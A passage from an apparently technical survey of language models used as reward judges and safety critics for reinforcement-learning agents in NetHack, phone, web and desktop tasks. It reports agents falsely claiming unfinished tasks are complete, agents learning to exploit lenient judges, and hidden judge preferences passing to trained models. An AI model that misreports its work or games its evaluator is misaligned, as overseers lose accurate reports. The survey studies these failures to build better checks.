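Their test set, RABench, used 50 of the principles. Four language models ranked the answers, an algorithm kept the orderings that enough of them agreed on, and two people checked each result. The annotators agreed on whether a ranking was valid 89% of the time, but their agreement corrected for chance was a moderate 0.57. The test therefore mainly measures whether the reward model interprets a principle as other language models do, although people filtered out rankings they thought were wrong. If a user means something unusual by "encouraging", the reward model could still apply the common interpretation.

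A reward model of this kind removes some of the steps between editing the principle and changing the chatbot's behaviour, but the chatbot still has to train on the new rewards, and a small edit to the principle could lead to a very different policy. *RewardAnything* also evaluates finished answers and generates written reasoning, which would be far too slow for every step of NetHack. A game-playing agent would need a much smaller reward model that takes both the principle and the observation as input, trained on labels for many different principles. This would require more labelling at the start, but later edits would take less work.

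## Human assumptions and biases that enter through the judge

A reward prompt is usually a few sentences long, but the judge has to apply it to thousands of situations the prompt doesn't mention. The judge fills the gaps using what it learned from its training text and from the later training that made it a helpful assistant. Some of what it adds is common sense that the user would have been glad to include, such as that doors are worth opening. It can also, out of habit, reuse an answer from a familiar game in one where that answer is wrong, or add preferences that the user never expressed and may not share.

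### Common sense that nobody wrote down

In Motif, Klissarov, D'Oro and colleagues still trained capable agents when their prompt gave Llama 2 no advice about NetHack. The model had to rely on common sense about what counts as good play.

This works only if the judge has accurate information about the game. When asked about NetHack, Llama 2 described the dungeon, the amulet and the rule that a dead character stays dead. FLAN-T5 XXL, an older language model, described it as a first-person shooter.

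People rely on this kind of knowledge too. In *Investigating Human Priors for Playing Video Games*, Dubey, Agrawal and colleagues (2018) measured this reliance by changing the look of a platform game while keeping its rules. Nobody told players that they had to avoid an enemy and spikes, take a key and reach a door. A different group of 120 people played each version.

| Change to the game's appearance | Minutes to finish | Deaths |
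|---|---|---|
| None | 1.8 | 3.3 |
| Plain blocks instead of pictures of objects | 4.3 | 11.1 |
| Misleading pictures, such as coins for enemies | 6.1 | 13.7 |
| Coloured blocks everywhere, hiding the objects | 7.7 | 20.2 |
| Objects, platforms and ladders all disguised | 20 | 40 |

In the original game, nearly everyone fetched the key before going to the door, but only 42 of the 120 players did so in the version with plain blocks. Many people gave up on the last version, so its average may understate how hard it was.

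In a simpler game, disguising the objects doubled the time people needed, from about one minute to two. A learning agent rewarded for novelty needed about 4 million actions for either version, compared with 3,000 and 6,500 for people. The agent had no assumptions about ladders or fire, so disguising them made little difference. A judge's reward can give an agent some of the advantage people get from their assumptions, but it also makes the agent vulnerable to misleading appearances. In the version where enemies look like coins, a judge that read "The player touched a coin" would probably reward the agent for dying.

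Common sense may also explain why agents trained on Motif's reward alone killed their pets in only about a third of games, while agents trained on the score almost always did. A pet helps the player fight monsters, but the agent can miss out on points when the pet kills them first, so an agent trained on the score has a reason to get rid of it.

Klissarov, D'Oro and colleagues take this as a sign that the reward captured human intuition. That is possible, but hard to establish because of how Motif processes its scores. Because of Motif's threshold, the agent lost nothing by kicking its kitten, and the harmless message "You swap places with your kitten." was also among the lowest-scoring. The only certain difference is that these agents no longer received game-score points for killing a pet. Agents trained on another reward that ignored pets might have spared them just as often, and without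 that comparison we can't tell how much the judge contributed.

### Habits from familiar cases

Kwon and colleagues tested GPT-3 on matrix games after shuffling which payoffs went with which actions. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, for example, both players normally do fairly well if they cooperate and badly if they both defect. After shuffling, mutual defection might bring the payoffs that usually go with mutual cooperation. The prompt did not name the game. The payoffs that satisfy an objective are the same wherever they appear, so a judge that used only the numbers would have done equally well on the original and shuffled games.

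GPT-3 did worse on the shuffled games for most objectives. Stating the objective improved its labelling accuracy by 48 percentage points with the usual arrangement and by 36 with the shuffled one. Kwon and colleagues suspect that GPT-3's training text included these well-known games, with particular payoffs for each pair of actions. They did not test this explanation. One way to test it would be to invent new games and shuffle those, which should not reduce accuracy if memorization caused the errors.

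Motif's judge favoured armour and weapons that the agents couldn't use, a preference that matches a standard strategy among NetHack players. It also tended to prefer longer messages, which Klissarov, D'Oro and colleagues think may have made the reward worse. A long message in NetHack may just mean that several things happened at once, some of which may be bad.

### Preferences the user never stated

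Social and cultural leanings are harder to catch than mistakes about a game, which someone can check against the rules. Much of the research on these leanings measures only the judgements. *Better Reward Models Are Not Always Less Biased* (2026) describes one such test, which turned datasets about social bias into pairs of texts and compared the scores that reward models gave them. Leading models favoured the text that went against a stereotype for race and religion, but the text that matched one for gender and profession.

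Their average bias was close to zero because these leanings cancelled out. A model that leans 10 points one way on two subjects and 10 points the other way on two more averages zero, but it isn't neutral on any of them. An agent trained on its scores might learn all four leanings, but this is a guess because the researchers did not train one.

Few experiments seem to have tested whether a judge's unstated preference passes to a system trained on its judgments. Two from 2026 used a deliberately trivial preference, a favourite animal, and trained language models rather than game-playing agents. Both build on *subliminal learning*, in which a model acquires a trait from data that has no apparent connection to that trait.

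Magistrali, Berdoz and colleagues (2026), in *Subliminal Signals in Preference Labels*, had one copy of Qwen 2.5 7B, the student, write five continuations for each prompt containing a sequence of numbers. A second copy was the judge. The researchers calculated how likely the judge was to produce each continuation under a neutral prompt and under a prompt telling it that it loved cats. They then paired the continuation whose likelihood rose most under the cat prompt, as the preferred item, with the one whose likelihood rose least or fell most, as the rejected item.

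In this training, the student saw only pairs of number sequences and which one the judge preferred. Afterwards, it was more likely than a control model to choose cats in multiple-choice questions about its favourite animal. Training with the labels reversed made it less likely to choose them. The pattern was the same for lions, and the effect was weaker for pandas. In some cases, a second round of training strengthened the preference.

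This experiment shows that preference labels can carry a hidden trait, but its design made that easy. Comparing the two prompts isolates the judge's preference for cats from the other influences on its scores, which a designer would be unlikely to do by accident. The judge also labelled all the pairs before each round of training, so the student was not learning from rewards on its current behaviour.

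Kim and Choi (2026), in *Subliminal Reinforcement Learning*, came closer to ordinary practice. They trained two small language models with GRPO to write lists of invented words or numbers. The judge was usually a copy of the student's starting model with a favourite animal, and its whole score became the reward. For each run, they trained a second student under a judge that preferred a different animal, then compared the two students. If B is how strongly a student favours elephants over tigers, one training step changes it by roughly

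ΔB ∝ Σ A(c) k(c)

A(c) is the reward for list c relative to the rewards for the other lists in its GRPO group. k(c) is positive if making that list more likely also shifts the student towards elephants. The student therefore moves towards elephants if the judge tends to give higher scores to lists with a positive k.

Kim and Choi tried 48 combinations of student, type of judge, type of list and pair of animals. Two failed an initial check. In 17 of the other 46, the students' preferences moved towards the judge's by a strict statistical test. The judges' preferences showed up in small details of their scoring. They favoured invented words with letters from the animal's name, and larger or smaller numbers depending on the animal. When the researchers removed only the part of the reward that differed between the two judges, the effect disappeared, which is strong evidence that this part caused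 it.

Changing "You love" to "You hate" before the animal's name in the judge's prompt left most of the judge's number preferences in place, so much of the effect came from mentioning the animal. This could be a problem for reward prompts, which often name something in order to forbid it. But Kim and Choi's judge scored each list of numbers by how likely the judge was to write it. A judge that reads a description and writes a verdict might not have this problem.

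The effects were small. A value of 0.035 on Kim and Choi's scale means that the two students' odds of naming one animal over the other differed by about 7%. In four of the successful combinations, the animal the student actually named hardly changed. The researchers also gave judges a preference for rude, harsh or persuasive answers, traits that matter more in a chatbot or negotiating agent than a favourite animal does, and report that these traits reached the students' answers in some cases.

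Kim and Choi detected no transfer when the judges came from a different model family. A judge's hidden traits are therefore unlikely to reach Motif's agents in the same way, since those agents are small networks trained from scratch. A preference could still reach them through the events the judge rewards. If a judge rated haggling as rude, for example, its agents might learn to pay the asking price. Neither experiment tested a social or cultural view of this kind.

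### Larger judges and retrained judges

A larger language model usually knows more, which should help with common sense. Klissarov, D'Oro and colleagues compared Llama 2 judges with 7, 13 and 70 billion parameters on reaching NetHack's third level. Agents succeeded more often with larger judges. On the Oracle task, agents trained with the largest judge also succeeded much more consistently. But most of those successes probably relied on the lookalike trick, so the Oracle result is poor evidence that a larger judge brings an agent closer to what the user wants.

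Zheng and colleagues compared Llama 3.1 judges with 8 and 70 billion parameters and found no such difference on the score and Oracle tasks. The two results are compatible if judging the opening levels takes only a certain amount of knowledge. The smaller Llama 3.1 model, released a year after Llama 2, may already have had enough. The judges might differ again on a harder part of the game. The score task may also be less sensitive to the judge's quality, just as it was less sensitive to the prompt's wording.

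These comparisons measured how well the agents played, not whether they picked up unwanted preferences. A larger judge may encode more knowledge of NetHack and still strongly favor certain negotiating styles. *Better Reward Models Are Not Always Less Biased* reports that models that did better on standard tests were not reliably less biased.

When a judge doesn't understand an environment, a designer can train it on examples. Klissarov, Hjelm and colleagues first tested how well language models understood several environments. In one test, they gave a model an observation and an action, and asked which of two observations came next. In another, they gave it two successive observations and asked which action linked them. The model did fairly poorly on both, where random guessing would have been right half the time. It could still provide useful rewards, perhaps because recognising progress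 takes less knowledge than predicting the result of each action.

PaliGemma, the judge, had trouble with the images themselves on the robot sweeping task, where agents had succeeded only 15% of the time. Its perplexity on captions of these images was 16.03, meaning it was about as uncertain of each next token as if choosing among 16 equally likely ones. The researchers then trained PaliGemma to produce captions that GPT-4o had written for images from the task. About 100 captioned images and a few passes through the data were enough to improve the agents' success substantially.

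PaliGemma kept most of its general knowledge. Its scores on standard tests of reasoning about images fell only slightly overall and improved on one test. When the researchers instead trained it to control the robot directly, any large gain in success came with a loss of earlier knowledge.

Adding captions is an easy remedy for a judge that can't recognise what is happening, although the evidence comes from a single task. It helps less when the judge has the wrong preferences, because the captions describe the scene but not which outcome is better. GPT-4o's choice of which details to include may also influence the judge. If the only problem is an unfamiliar rule, explaining it in one sentence of the prompt may be enough, as it was when the researchers changed the colours in Wordle.

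*Toward Robust LLM-Based Judges* (2026) describes training a judge against biases directly. The researchers add misleading surface features to pairs of answers and reward the judge for still choosing the better one. They start the judge's training with 100 examples of GPT-4o's reasoning for each type of bias. The method requires someone to have thought of the bias and to know which answer is better, so it should work better for a preference for long answers than for a disagreement about what counts as polite.

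### Whose norms does the agent learn?

Human-like assumptions arguably make agents safer. No user can list everything an agent should avoid, and the agents trained on NetHack's score show what can happen when the reward is wrong on one of these points. A judge with human assumptions, such as that people should be kind to their pets, might prevent many such problems without anyone having to foresee them.

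Llama 2's assumptions came from text that people had written and from the preferences of people who helped to fine-tune it, and the person writing the reward prompt may not share them. Suppose a user asks for a "fair" result, and the agent can choose between an outcome that pays the two players 3 each and one that pays them 2 and 9. Equality and Rawlsian fairness favour the first, while total welfare favours the second. The judge's rewards will reflect one of these meanings of "fair", and the user may not find out which until the agent has learned it. People can also disagree about how to arrange a living room, as the disputed vase in the Housekeep experiment showed.

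Rewards written in code also contain norms, such as someone's decision that killing a pet should earn points in NetHack. A programmer can find and delete that rule, but a judge's assumptions are spread across billions of parameters and may change when the designer switches to another model. An instruction about something else can also override them. For example, the Monster Slayer's prompt made attacking the player's dog more rewarding.

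Relying on the judge's assumptions is easiest to justify when nearly everyone shares them and someone checks how the agent behaves. When people disagree, the designer should state the norm in the reward prompt so that users can at least read it and object.

Designers can find some unstated norms before training. They can expose order bias by swapping the two items the judge compares. They can test for other biases by changing a detail that shouldn't matter, such as a negotiator's nationality, and checking whether the reward changes. Using judges from different model families may reveal assumptions that only one of them makes, but not those they share. To test whether a bias affects agents' behaviour, researchers could borrow Kim and Choi's paired design for game-playing agents. They would train two sets of agents with judges that differ in a single social attitude, then compare the agents'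 behaviour.

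## Judges as reward for web and computer-use agents

A *computer-use agent* is a model that reads images and text and operates websites, phone apps or desktop programs by clicking, typing and scrolling. To train one, a designer needs a way to tell whether it did what the user asked. In NetHack, the game's code can confirm that an agent has reached the stairs, but computer-use tasks rarely have a built-in check like this.

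### Where hand-written checks run out

Benchmarks for these agents often include a check for whether the agent completed each task. AndroidWorld, a set of phone tasks, comes with Python scripts that inspect the state of the device. A script could, for example, look for the event the agent was supposed to add to a calendar. Wang, Gu and colleagues (2026), in *Benchmarking LLM Judges for Mobile Agent Evaluation*, point out that someone has to write a separate check for each task. The check also needs access to the app's data, which most websites and commercial programs don't provide.

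A screenshot is a poor substitute for access to the computer's true state. *Reinforcement Learning in GUI Agents* (Hu, Liu and colleagues, 2026) describes that state as including files, memory and network connections that the screen may not show. For example, a document can look the same whether or not the agent saved it.

Hand-written checks are also sometimes wrong. Experts reviewed 1,302 web-agent trajectories for *AgentRewardBench* (Lù and Kazemnejad, 2025). The rule-based checks in common benchmarks tended to count fewer successes than the experts did, since a rule may not cover every way of completing a task.

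A language model can write both a task and the code that checks whether it was completed. *OSReward* (Sun, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) used this method to collect runs on Ubuntu computers. Gemini 3.1 Pro received a screenshot of a program and wrote several tasks, each with a function that read the resulting file or the output of a command. A second model reviewed the tasks, and the system discarded functions that failed to run. This works when the result ends up in a file. Otherwise, the system has to use a judge, with a hint about what to inspect.

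### From an instruction to a policy update

Suppose a user tells a desktop agent to rename the "Total" column of a spreadsheet to "Revenue" and save the file. At each step, the agent receives a screenshot, writes a sentence or two of reasoning, and issues an action such as a click at certain coordinates. After a dozen steps, it has typed the new name and pressed the save shortcut. The program opens a window for choosing the file format, but the agent ignores it and writes that the task is complete.

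In Sun, Cheng and colleagues' set-up, the judge receives the instruction, the agent's reasoning and actions from every step, and the last five screenshots. The prompt warns that the agent's log may contain false claims of success and that a listed action may not have worked. It also tells the judge to fail an agent that answers a question from memory without confirming the answer in the environment, even if the answer is correct. The judge writes a short explanation and a verdict of success or failure, which code can turn into a reward of 1 or 0.

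The learning algorithm is often GRPO. If the judge approves three of eight attempts at a task, the average reward is 0.375 and the standard deviation is about 0.48. GRPO subtracts the average from each reward and divides by the standard deviation, which gives each approved attempt 1.29 and each rejected one −0.77. The update then makes every action in the approved attempts more likely. If the attempt that left the window unanswered is among the three, the agent learns to stop early as strongly as it learns to finish the task.

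A lenient judge can also give the agent no learning signal. If it approves all eight attempts, they get the same reward, so the converted rewards are zero and training doesn't favor the good attempts over the bad ones.

### Rewarding the outcome or the steps

The verdict on the spreadsheet task is an *outcome reward*, a single number for the whole run. A *step reward* judges an individual action or a small group of actions. Hu and colleagues say a run usually takes 50 to 200 steps, which makes credit assignment hard with an outcome reward alone. Step rewards help, as they did for Lafite-RL's robot arm, but the judge has to know which steps were useful. This can be difficult because an odd-looking route through a program's menus may be a good one.

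The early systems rewarded outcomes. In 2024, Pan and colleagues built an evaluator that judged finished runs, so that an agent could learn by imitating the successful ones. DigiRL, from the same year, used a model's judgments as the reward for reinforcement learning on phone tasks. According to Wang and colleagues, this worked substantially better than training by imitation alone. WebRL and SEAgent later used related methods to train web and desktop agents.

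*CODA* (Sun, Cao and colleagues, 2025) derives step rewards from judgements of whole runs. Its agent works in scientific software, such as the astronomy program Celestia. A planner decides what to do next, and a fixed executor turns the plan into a click or keystroke. The judge takes all the screenshots from a run and outputs whether the run succeeded, which steps were redundant, and where the first error occurred. If the run succeeded with no redundant steps or errors, the system labels every action in it as correct.

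During training, the planner writes several plans for the same moment in such a run. The executor turns each plan into an action a, which the system compares with the labelled action a*:

r = 1[type(a) = type(a*)] + similarity(a, a*)

The first term is 1 if the two actions are of the same type, such as clicks, and 0 otherwise. The second lies between 0 and 1 and, for two clicks, measures how close together they are. If the labelled action is a click on Celestia's "Time" menu, a plan that leads to a click on that menu gets a reward of nearly 2, while one that leads to typing gets little or nothing.

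This gives the planner useful feedback on every step, but it rewards only the actions the earlier run took. A keyboard shortcut that opens the same menu would earn a low reward. A false positive is also harmful, because it labels every action in a failed run as correct.

The planner's starting model completed 7.6% of the tasks in four scientific programs. Planners trained separately for each program completed 14.4%, and a single planner trained on those planners' approved runs completed 21.0%. Sun, Cao and colleagues did not repeat the training with a weaker judge, so these figures don't show how much the judge's quality contributed.

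Judges are worse at grading a run than at deciding whether it succeeded. Sun, Cheng and colleagues had judges rate successful runs for efficiency and for whether the agent had stayed within the user's request. The best judge scored 63.5, where giving every run the same rating would score 50. Judges tended to give the top rating for staying within the request almost regardless of what the agent had done. A designer who wants finer rewards than a yes or no should therefore first check the judge's grades against human ones.

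### Precision and recall

*Precision* is the share of approved runs that really succeeded, and it falls when successes are rare. *Recall*, written t in the earlier calculations, is the share of successful runs that the judge approves.

Lù and Kazemnejad created a common test for these measures. Its trajectories come from agents built on four language models and run on five web benchmarks. Experts recorded side effects and repetitive behaviour as well as success, so the test can also show whether a judge detects when an agent finished the task but changed something else along the way.

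Because general-purpose judges are weak, some researchers have trained specialised ones. WebJudge, from 2025, includes a 7-billion-parameter model trained to judge web trajectories. Sun, Cao and colleagues trained a 72-billion-parameter judge on 4,700 judgements by GPT-4o and Gemini 2.5 Pro, keeping only those that agreed with a verified result. The table shows how this and three further changes affected the judge's performance on AgentRewardBench and on 377 runs in scientific software.

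| Judge | Web: precision | Web: recall | Science: precision | Science: recall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained model, one query | 64.5% | 83.4% | 41.5% | 80.1% |
| Trained model, one query | 73.5% | 79.0% | 43.7% | 80.1% |
| Four queries, all must approve | 76.1% | 79.5% | 58.6% | 75.3% |
| The same, with mixed image sizes | 78.9% | 77.4% | 65.7% | 77.9% |
| The same, with two models | 81.2% | 76.8% | 69.5% | 74.2% |

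Training the judge helped on websites but hardly at all on scientific software. Requiring four approvals and varying the image size between queries helped more there. Small images let the judge follow a whole long run, while large ones show details such as a number in a text box. The system can also query the judge with small images first to reject obvious failures with less compute.

With a single query, more than half of the science runs that the judge approved were failures, probably because successes were rare. If about 13% of these runs succeeded, the agent's usual rate in this software, the untrained judge approved roughly one failure in six and the final version about one in twenty. Nearly a third of the final version's approvals were still wrong.

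### Approving tasks the agent did not finish

Sun, Cheng and colleagues tested 27 judges on 1,019 new trajectories from websites, phones, and Windows and Ubuntu computers. Three people independently labelled each trajectory. All three agreed on 75% of them, and senior reviewers decided the rest.

The first two columns of results in the table cover all 1,019 runs. The last two cover OSReward-Hard, a subset of 284 runs, mostly ones the annotators had disagreed about.

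| Judge | Successes approved | Failures caught | Successes approved, hard | Failures caught, hard |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 91.1% | 88.9% | 69.8% | 69.7% |
| GPT-5.5 | 91.8% | 87.8% | 66.3% | 67.7% |
| GPT-5.2 | 73.0% | 92.2% | 30.2% | 77.3% |
| GPT-4o | 96.8% | 69.0% | 90.7% | 17.2% |
| Qwen3-VL-30B | 99.8% | 46.3% | 98.8% | 1.5% |

Claude Opus 4.8 was the most accurate overall, at 89.7%, close to the 90% that the researchers describe as a common target for a judge used in training. Most of the other judges were too lenient. Across all the judges, wrong approvals outnumbered wrong rejections three to one, and two-thirds of all errors were approvals of unfinished tasks. GPT-4o, which supplied the graded rewards in *Mobile-R1*, missed almost a third of the failures, although *Mobile-R1* used a different prompt and its own tasks.

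In one of the paper's examples, the user wanted the agent to run the command "git status". The command never appeared on the screen, but the agent described its work as if the task was complete, and several judges approved it. In another, the agent entered a plausible formula in a spreadsheet and saved the file. The formula returned zero, although the data it was supposed to process was clearly nonzero.

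Sun, Cheng and colleagues changed one part of the input at a time to find out what the judges relied on. Supplying different screenshots changed average accuracy by less than half a point, with no clear trend between one final screenshot and 16. Removing the written reasoning and actions lowered accuracy by 7.2 points and reversed 22.7% of verdicts, whereas rerunning the same judge with some randomness reversed 6% to 9%. The loss of accuracy was several times larger on websites, where the text an agent typed may no longer be visible in the last few screenshots.

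The researchers conclude that judges rely more on the agent's account than on the screen, which would explain why a confident claim at the end can mislead them. The evidence for this reliance is good, but the explanation is less certain. When the researchers removed the reasoning and kept the list of actions, accuracy fell by 1.8 points. It should have risen if the reasoning misled the judges more than it informed them. The reasoning may still reduce accuracy in runs that end with a false claim and improve it in the rest. Deleting only the final claim from those runs would be a more direct test.

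On OSReward-Hard, Claude Opus 4.8's accuracy dropped to 69.7%. About 70% of the runs in this subset are failures, so a judge that rejected every run would have been about as accurate. The subset exaggerates the problem because the researchers chose a high share of failures whose records resemble successes. But an agent in training may produce more of these failures over time, because it is rewarded when the judge mistakes them for successes.

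Judges also have difficulty with long runs. On OSWorld, a benchmark of desktop tasks, they agreed with the benchmark's checks 76% of the time on shorter runs and 57% on runs of more than 16 steps. False positives rose from 20% to 37%. The last five screenshots often aren't enough to confirm what happened forty steps earlier. Some of the apparent false positives may be correct, though, if OSWorld's checks miss successes as the web benchmarks' checks do.

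Combining judges helped very little. A majority vote among the best three was only about one point more accurate than the best one, because they tended to make the same mistakes. The researchers also report that for 99% of the runs, at least one judge in the pool gave the right verdict. This figure is not very informative, because the pool included judges that approved almost everything and others that rejected a great deal. A useless pair of judges, one that always approves and one that always rejects, would reach 100%.

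### What a good verdict costs

At the prices of May 2026, judging the 1,019 runs once cost about $45 with GPT-5.5 and $86 or more with Claude Opus 4.8. Training needs many more verdicts than that. Sun, Cheng and colleagues give the example of a modest training run with 200 updates, 16 tasks per update and 16 attempts at each task:

200 × 16 × 16 = 51,200 verdicts

They estimate that these would cost about $4,000 with Claude Opus 4.8 and $2,300 with GPT-5.5. A research group usually needs many runs to try different settings and restart after failures.

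They therefore trained two cheaper judges, OS-Shepherd-9B and OS-Shepherd-35B, named for their size in billions of parameters. In the first stage, several strong judges labelled a large collection of trajectories, and the researchers kept only those on which the judges were almost unanimous. The small models learned from about 97,000 examples to reproduce the strong judges' verdicts and reasoning.

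The second stage focused on false claims of success. The researchers collected about 3,100 trajectories. Most were failures that the small model had approved but sometimes judged correctly when queried repeatedly. They trained the model on these trajectories with GRPO, giving a reward of 1 for a correct verdict, 0.1 for a wrong verdict in the right format, and 0 for a badly formatted answer. According to the researchers, this stage did little to improve the model's overall ability to tell successes from failures. It made the model stricter, so it caught more failures but also rejected more successes.

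After both training stages, the 9-billion-parameter judge was 86.1% accurate on the full set, up from 76.7%. It correctly identified 86.0% of failures, up from 59.9%, and approved 86.6% of successes, down from 98.9%. On OSReward-Hard, it identified 57.6% of failures, up from 14.1%. The larger model did about the same. The 51,200 verdicts would cost about $68 with the smaller model.

This is a large improvement for the resources used, but there are two reasons for caution. The filter removed trajectories on which the strong judges disagreed, so it kept any on which they were all wrong, and these judges often make the same mistakes. Sun, Cheng and colleagues also did not train any agents with the OS-Shepherd models. They tested the models on runs by agents that had not been trained to score well with them, and judging such runs is easier than supplying the reward during training.

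### Does a better judge train a better agent?

Wang and colleagues collected 931 phone trajectories covering 68 apps, which people labelled as successes or failures. They then tested 30 judges, made by combining six prompting methods with five language models. The judges were between 76.4% and 90.9% accurate.

The most accurate judge was also the simplest. It received the instruction, the list of actions and up to 48 screenshots spread evenly over the run. Using 16 sharper screenshots instead worked slightly better with both models tested, and reached 91.2% accuracy with GPT-5-mini. Neither version included the agent's own reasoning. In a separate test with three screenshots, adding the reasoning raised GPT-5-mini's accuracy by 1.7 points and made no difference to Qwen2.5-VL-72B's. A designer who worries that the agent's claims could mislead the judge could therefore leave the reasoning out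 and lose little accuracy, at least on phones, where runs are fairly short and screenshots from the whole run can replace it.

Leniency depended on the prompt as well as the model. GPT-5-mini approved 95.1% of successful runs with the simple prompt, but 61.9% with a prompt that showed it only the last screen and a list of what was on it, because a task completed halfway through a run often leaves no trace at the end. Wang and colleagues also looked at runs that the models misjudged with nearly all the more elaborate prompts. GPT-5-mini's errors were mostly wrong rejections (30 of 48), while Qwen2.5-VL-72B's were overwhelmingly wrong approvals (71 of 78). Qwen often missed a condition in the instruction, such as the requirement that a parking lot be the nearest one, or accepted a partly completed task.

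In the training experiment, the researchers used GRPO to train the same 7-billion-parameter agent separately with each of four sources of reward. One was AndroidWorld's own checks, and the other three were the simple judge running on different models. The researchers trained the agents on AndroidWorld's easy tasks and tested them all with its checks. The table gives judge accuracy for the AndroidWorld trajectories only.

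| Source of reward | Judge accuracy | Easy tasks, best checkpoint | All tasks, best checkpoint | All tasks, end of training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AndroidWorld's checks | 94.6% | 54.6% | 36.8% | 36.8% |
| GPT-5-mini | 92.2% | 45.4% | 30.2% | 30.2% |
| GPT-5.2 | 88.8% | 42.6% | 27.9% | 25.9% |
| Qwen2.5-VL-72B | 88.8% | 39.9% | 26.4% | 25.9% |

Agents trained with more accurate rewards performed better, but four agents are too few to measure how strong the link is. The reported computing time suggests one training run per reward source. The researchers tested each agent with three random seeds, which shows how much the test results vary but not how much they would vary between training runs.

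The gap between the top two agents is also too large for accuracy alone to explain. AndroidWorld's checks were 2.4 points more accurate than GPT-5-mini, and the agent trained on them did 9.2 points better on the easy tasks. GPT-5-mini was 3.4 points more accurate than GPT-5.2, but the agent trained with it did only 2.8 points better. The agent trained on the checks had an advantage because the same checks graded the test, so it could learn any quirks they had. Wang and colleagues therefore treat its result as an upper limit.

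GPT-5.2 and Qwen were equally accurate judges, so comparing them gives a rough idea of how the effects of false positives and false negatives differ. GPT-5.2's precision was 93.7% and Qwen's was 80.2%, so Qwen rewarded far more failures. The agent trained with GPT-5.2 did 2.7 points better on the easy tasks at its best checkpoint, but the two agents tied on the full set at the end of training. The researchers call this suggestive. It is consistent with Rad and colleagues' experiments with artificial errors, where false positives did somewhat more harm than false negatives. These results are a reason to prefer the stricter of two equally accurate judges, but not to give up much accuracy for strictness.

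The evidence is much better for another use of judges, ranking agents. Across the 30 judges, accuracy had a rank correlation of 0.89 with how well a judge's ranking of agents matched the human ranking, while precision had no correlation with it. A judge that rejects nearly everything can have high precision and still rank agents badly, so precision alone is a poor basis for choosing one judge for both uses.

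### Looking for evidence beyond the recording

A better model can't recover a fact that the recording doesn't contain. In the spreadsheet task, the last screenshots might show the new column name whether or not the file on disk had changed. Wang and colleagues found several cases on phones where the agent had changed a setting but no screenshot showed it.

*ProRe* (2025) describes a reward system that goes back to the environment and looks. It divides the work between a *reasoner*, which is a general language model, and *evaluator agents* that know how to operate the software. In the spreadsheet task, the process might run as follows:

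1. The agent finishes its run and leaves the computer as it is.
2. The reasoner works out what should now be true and writes a *probing task*, such as "open the saved file and report the column names".
3. An evaluator agent carries out the probing task and returns what it found.
4. The reasoner compares this with the user's instruction. If the file still has a column called "Total", the run fails, whatever the agent wrote at the end.

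The reasoner now only has to decide what to check and whether the answers fit together. General language models are better at this than at interpreting a long series of unfamiliar screens.

Probing increased the accuracy of the rewards by 4.0% on desktop tasks and 6.5% on web tasks. It also raised agents' success rates by up to 22.4% when the reward system guided extra computation while the agents worked on a task. That figure doesn't show how much an agent would improve from training on the rewards.

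Probing needs a live environment in its final state, so it doesn't work on recorded trajectories. It also adds a second agent's run to each verdict, which would be expensive over 51,200 verdicts. Like the agent it is checking, the evaluator agent can click on the wrong thing. Probing can also change the state being checked. Opening an email marks it as read, and closing a program to inspect its file may discard the agent's unsaved work. A designer could avoid this by copying the virtual machine before each probe, but this isn't possible for a live shopping website.

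SmartSnap requires the agent being trained to gather proof that it completed the task. In the spreadsheet example, the agent might save the file, reopen it, and submit a screenshot of the new column name. The judge would then decide whether the screenshot proved that the agent had done what the user asked, and an agent with no proof would earn no reward. This suits long runs because the agent can capture evidence of the important change when it happens, before the evidence disappears from view. It also encourages the agent to check its own work. An agent that reopened the file, for example, might discover that it had not saved it.

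The weakness of this arrangement is that the agent chooses what the judge sees. A screenshot can prove that a column has a new name, but not that the agent left the other columns alone. An agent that deleted one by accident would have no reason to include a screenshot showing that it was missing. If the instruction forbids something, the judge still needs the full list of actions or a probe that the agent doesn't control.

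## Language models as safety critics and constraint checkers

An agent can do what its user asked and still cause harm, as when a desktop agent renames the right column but deletes another. Most judges in earlier sections measured how well the agent pursued a goal. A *safety critic* is a judge that checks for behaviour the agent should avoid whatever its goal, such as driving into water or pouring bleach into acid.

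A designer could combine the task goal and the safety rules into one reward, but then the agent will accept an accident if the reward for finishing early exceeds the penalty for the accident. A constraint instead limits how much harm the agent may cause, regardless of the reward.

### A budget for harm

Safe reinforcement learning usually adds a second number to each step. Besides the reward, the agent incurs a cost, which is often 1 if it breaks a rule on that step and 0 if it doesn't. With J(π) still the policy's expected return, write J_C(π) for its expected total cost and H for the budget. The constrained problem is

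maximise J(π) subject to J_C(π) ≤ H

Suppose the cost budget is 1. Plan A earns a reward of 10 at a cost of 2, and plan B earns 8 at a cost of 0.5. Reward alone favors A, but A is over budget, so the agent has to choose B.

Many algorithms turn the constraint into a penalty with weight α:

maximise J(π) − αJ_C(π)

Plan A is now worth 10 − 2α and plan B is worth 8 − 0.5α, so B is worth more once α exceeds 2/1.5, or about 1.33. A designer can't easily guess that number in advance, so the algorithm adjusts α during training. It raises α while the average cost is over budget and lowers it while the cost is under budget.

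The budget limits only the average cost. An agent that picks plan A a third of the time and plan B otherwise has an average cost of exactly 1 and an average reward of about 8.67, which is higher than the reward for always choosing B. This is fine if the cost represents a scratched table, but if it represents a burned child, the designer needs something that blocks the action itself.

### Where the language model fits

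A kitchen robot might have the rule "never put metal in the microwave". The language model can apply this rule in three places.

As a *cost signal*, the language model reads a caption of each step during training and outputs 1 when metal goes into the microwave. At best, this keeps the average cost, measured by the model's outputs, within the budget. The robot may have to put metal in the microwave many times before it learns not to, and the trained policy can still do it.

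A language model used as a *filter* checks each action before the robot carries it out. If every command has to pass through the filter, it blocks every action it classifies as unsafe, even if the policy is bad. But it lets through unsafe actions it fails to detect, and each false alarm stops the robot's work.

As a *translator*, the language model turns the rule into a condition that code can check, such as whether the object's material is metal and its destination is the microwave. The code applies this condition the same way every time, and a person can read it first. The code checks only the condition as written, so a ceramic plate with a gold rim may pass. The designer can use the condition as a cost or a filter. *Learning Natural Language Constraints for Safe Reinforcement Learning of Language Agents* (2025) describes this step as a mapping from a written rule to a cost function. In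 *Safe Reinforcement Learning with Natural Language Constraints* (2020), Yang, Hu and colleagues trained an early version, a network that turns written constraints into representations of forbidden states.

### Learning from predicted costs

*LMPriors* (Choi, Cundy and colleagues, 2022) tested a language model's common sense in a grid world where an agent had to reach a goal on an island. Entering the water counted as a safety violation but didn't reduce the agent's reward. The researchers described a robot that was not waterproof and had GPT-3 rate four positions as good, neutral or bad: in the water, close to it, neither close nor far, and far from it. They averaged over GPT-3's possible answers, weighted by their probabilities, to get extra rewards of −1, −0.3, 0.6 and 0.95, respectively.

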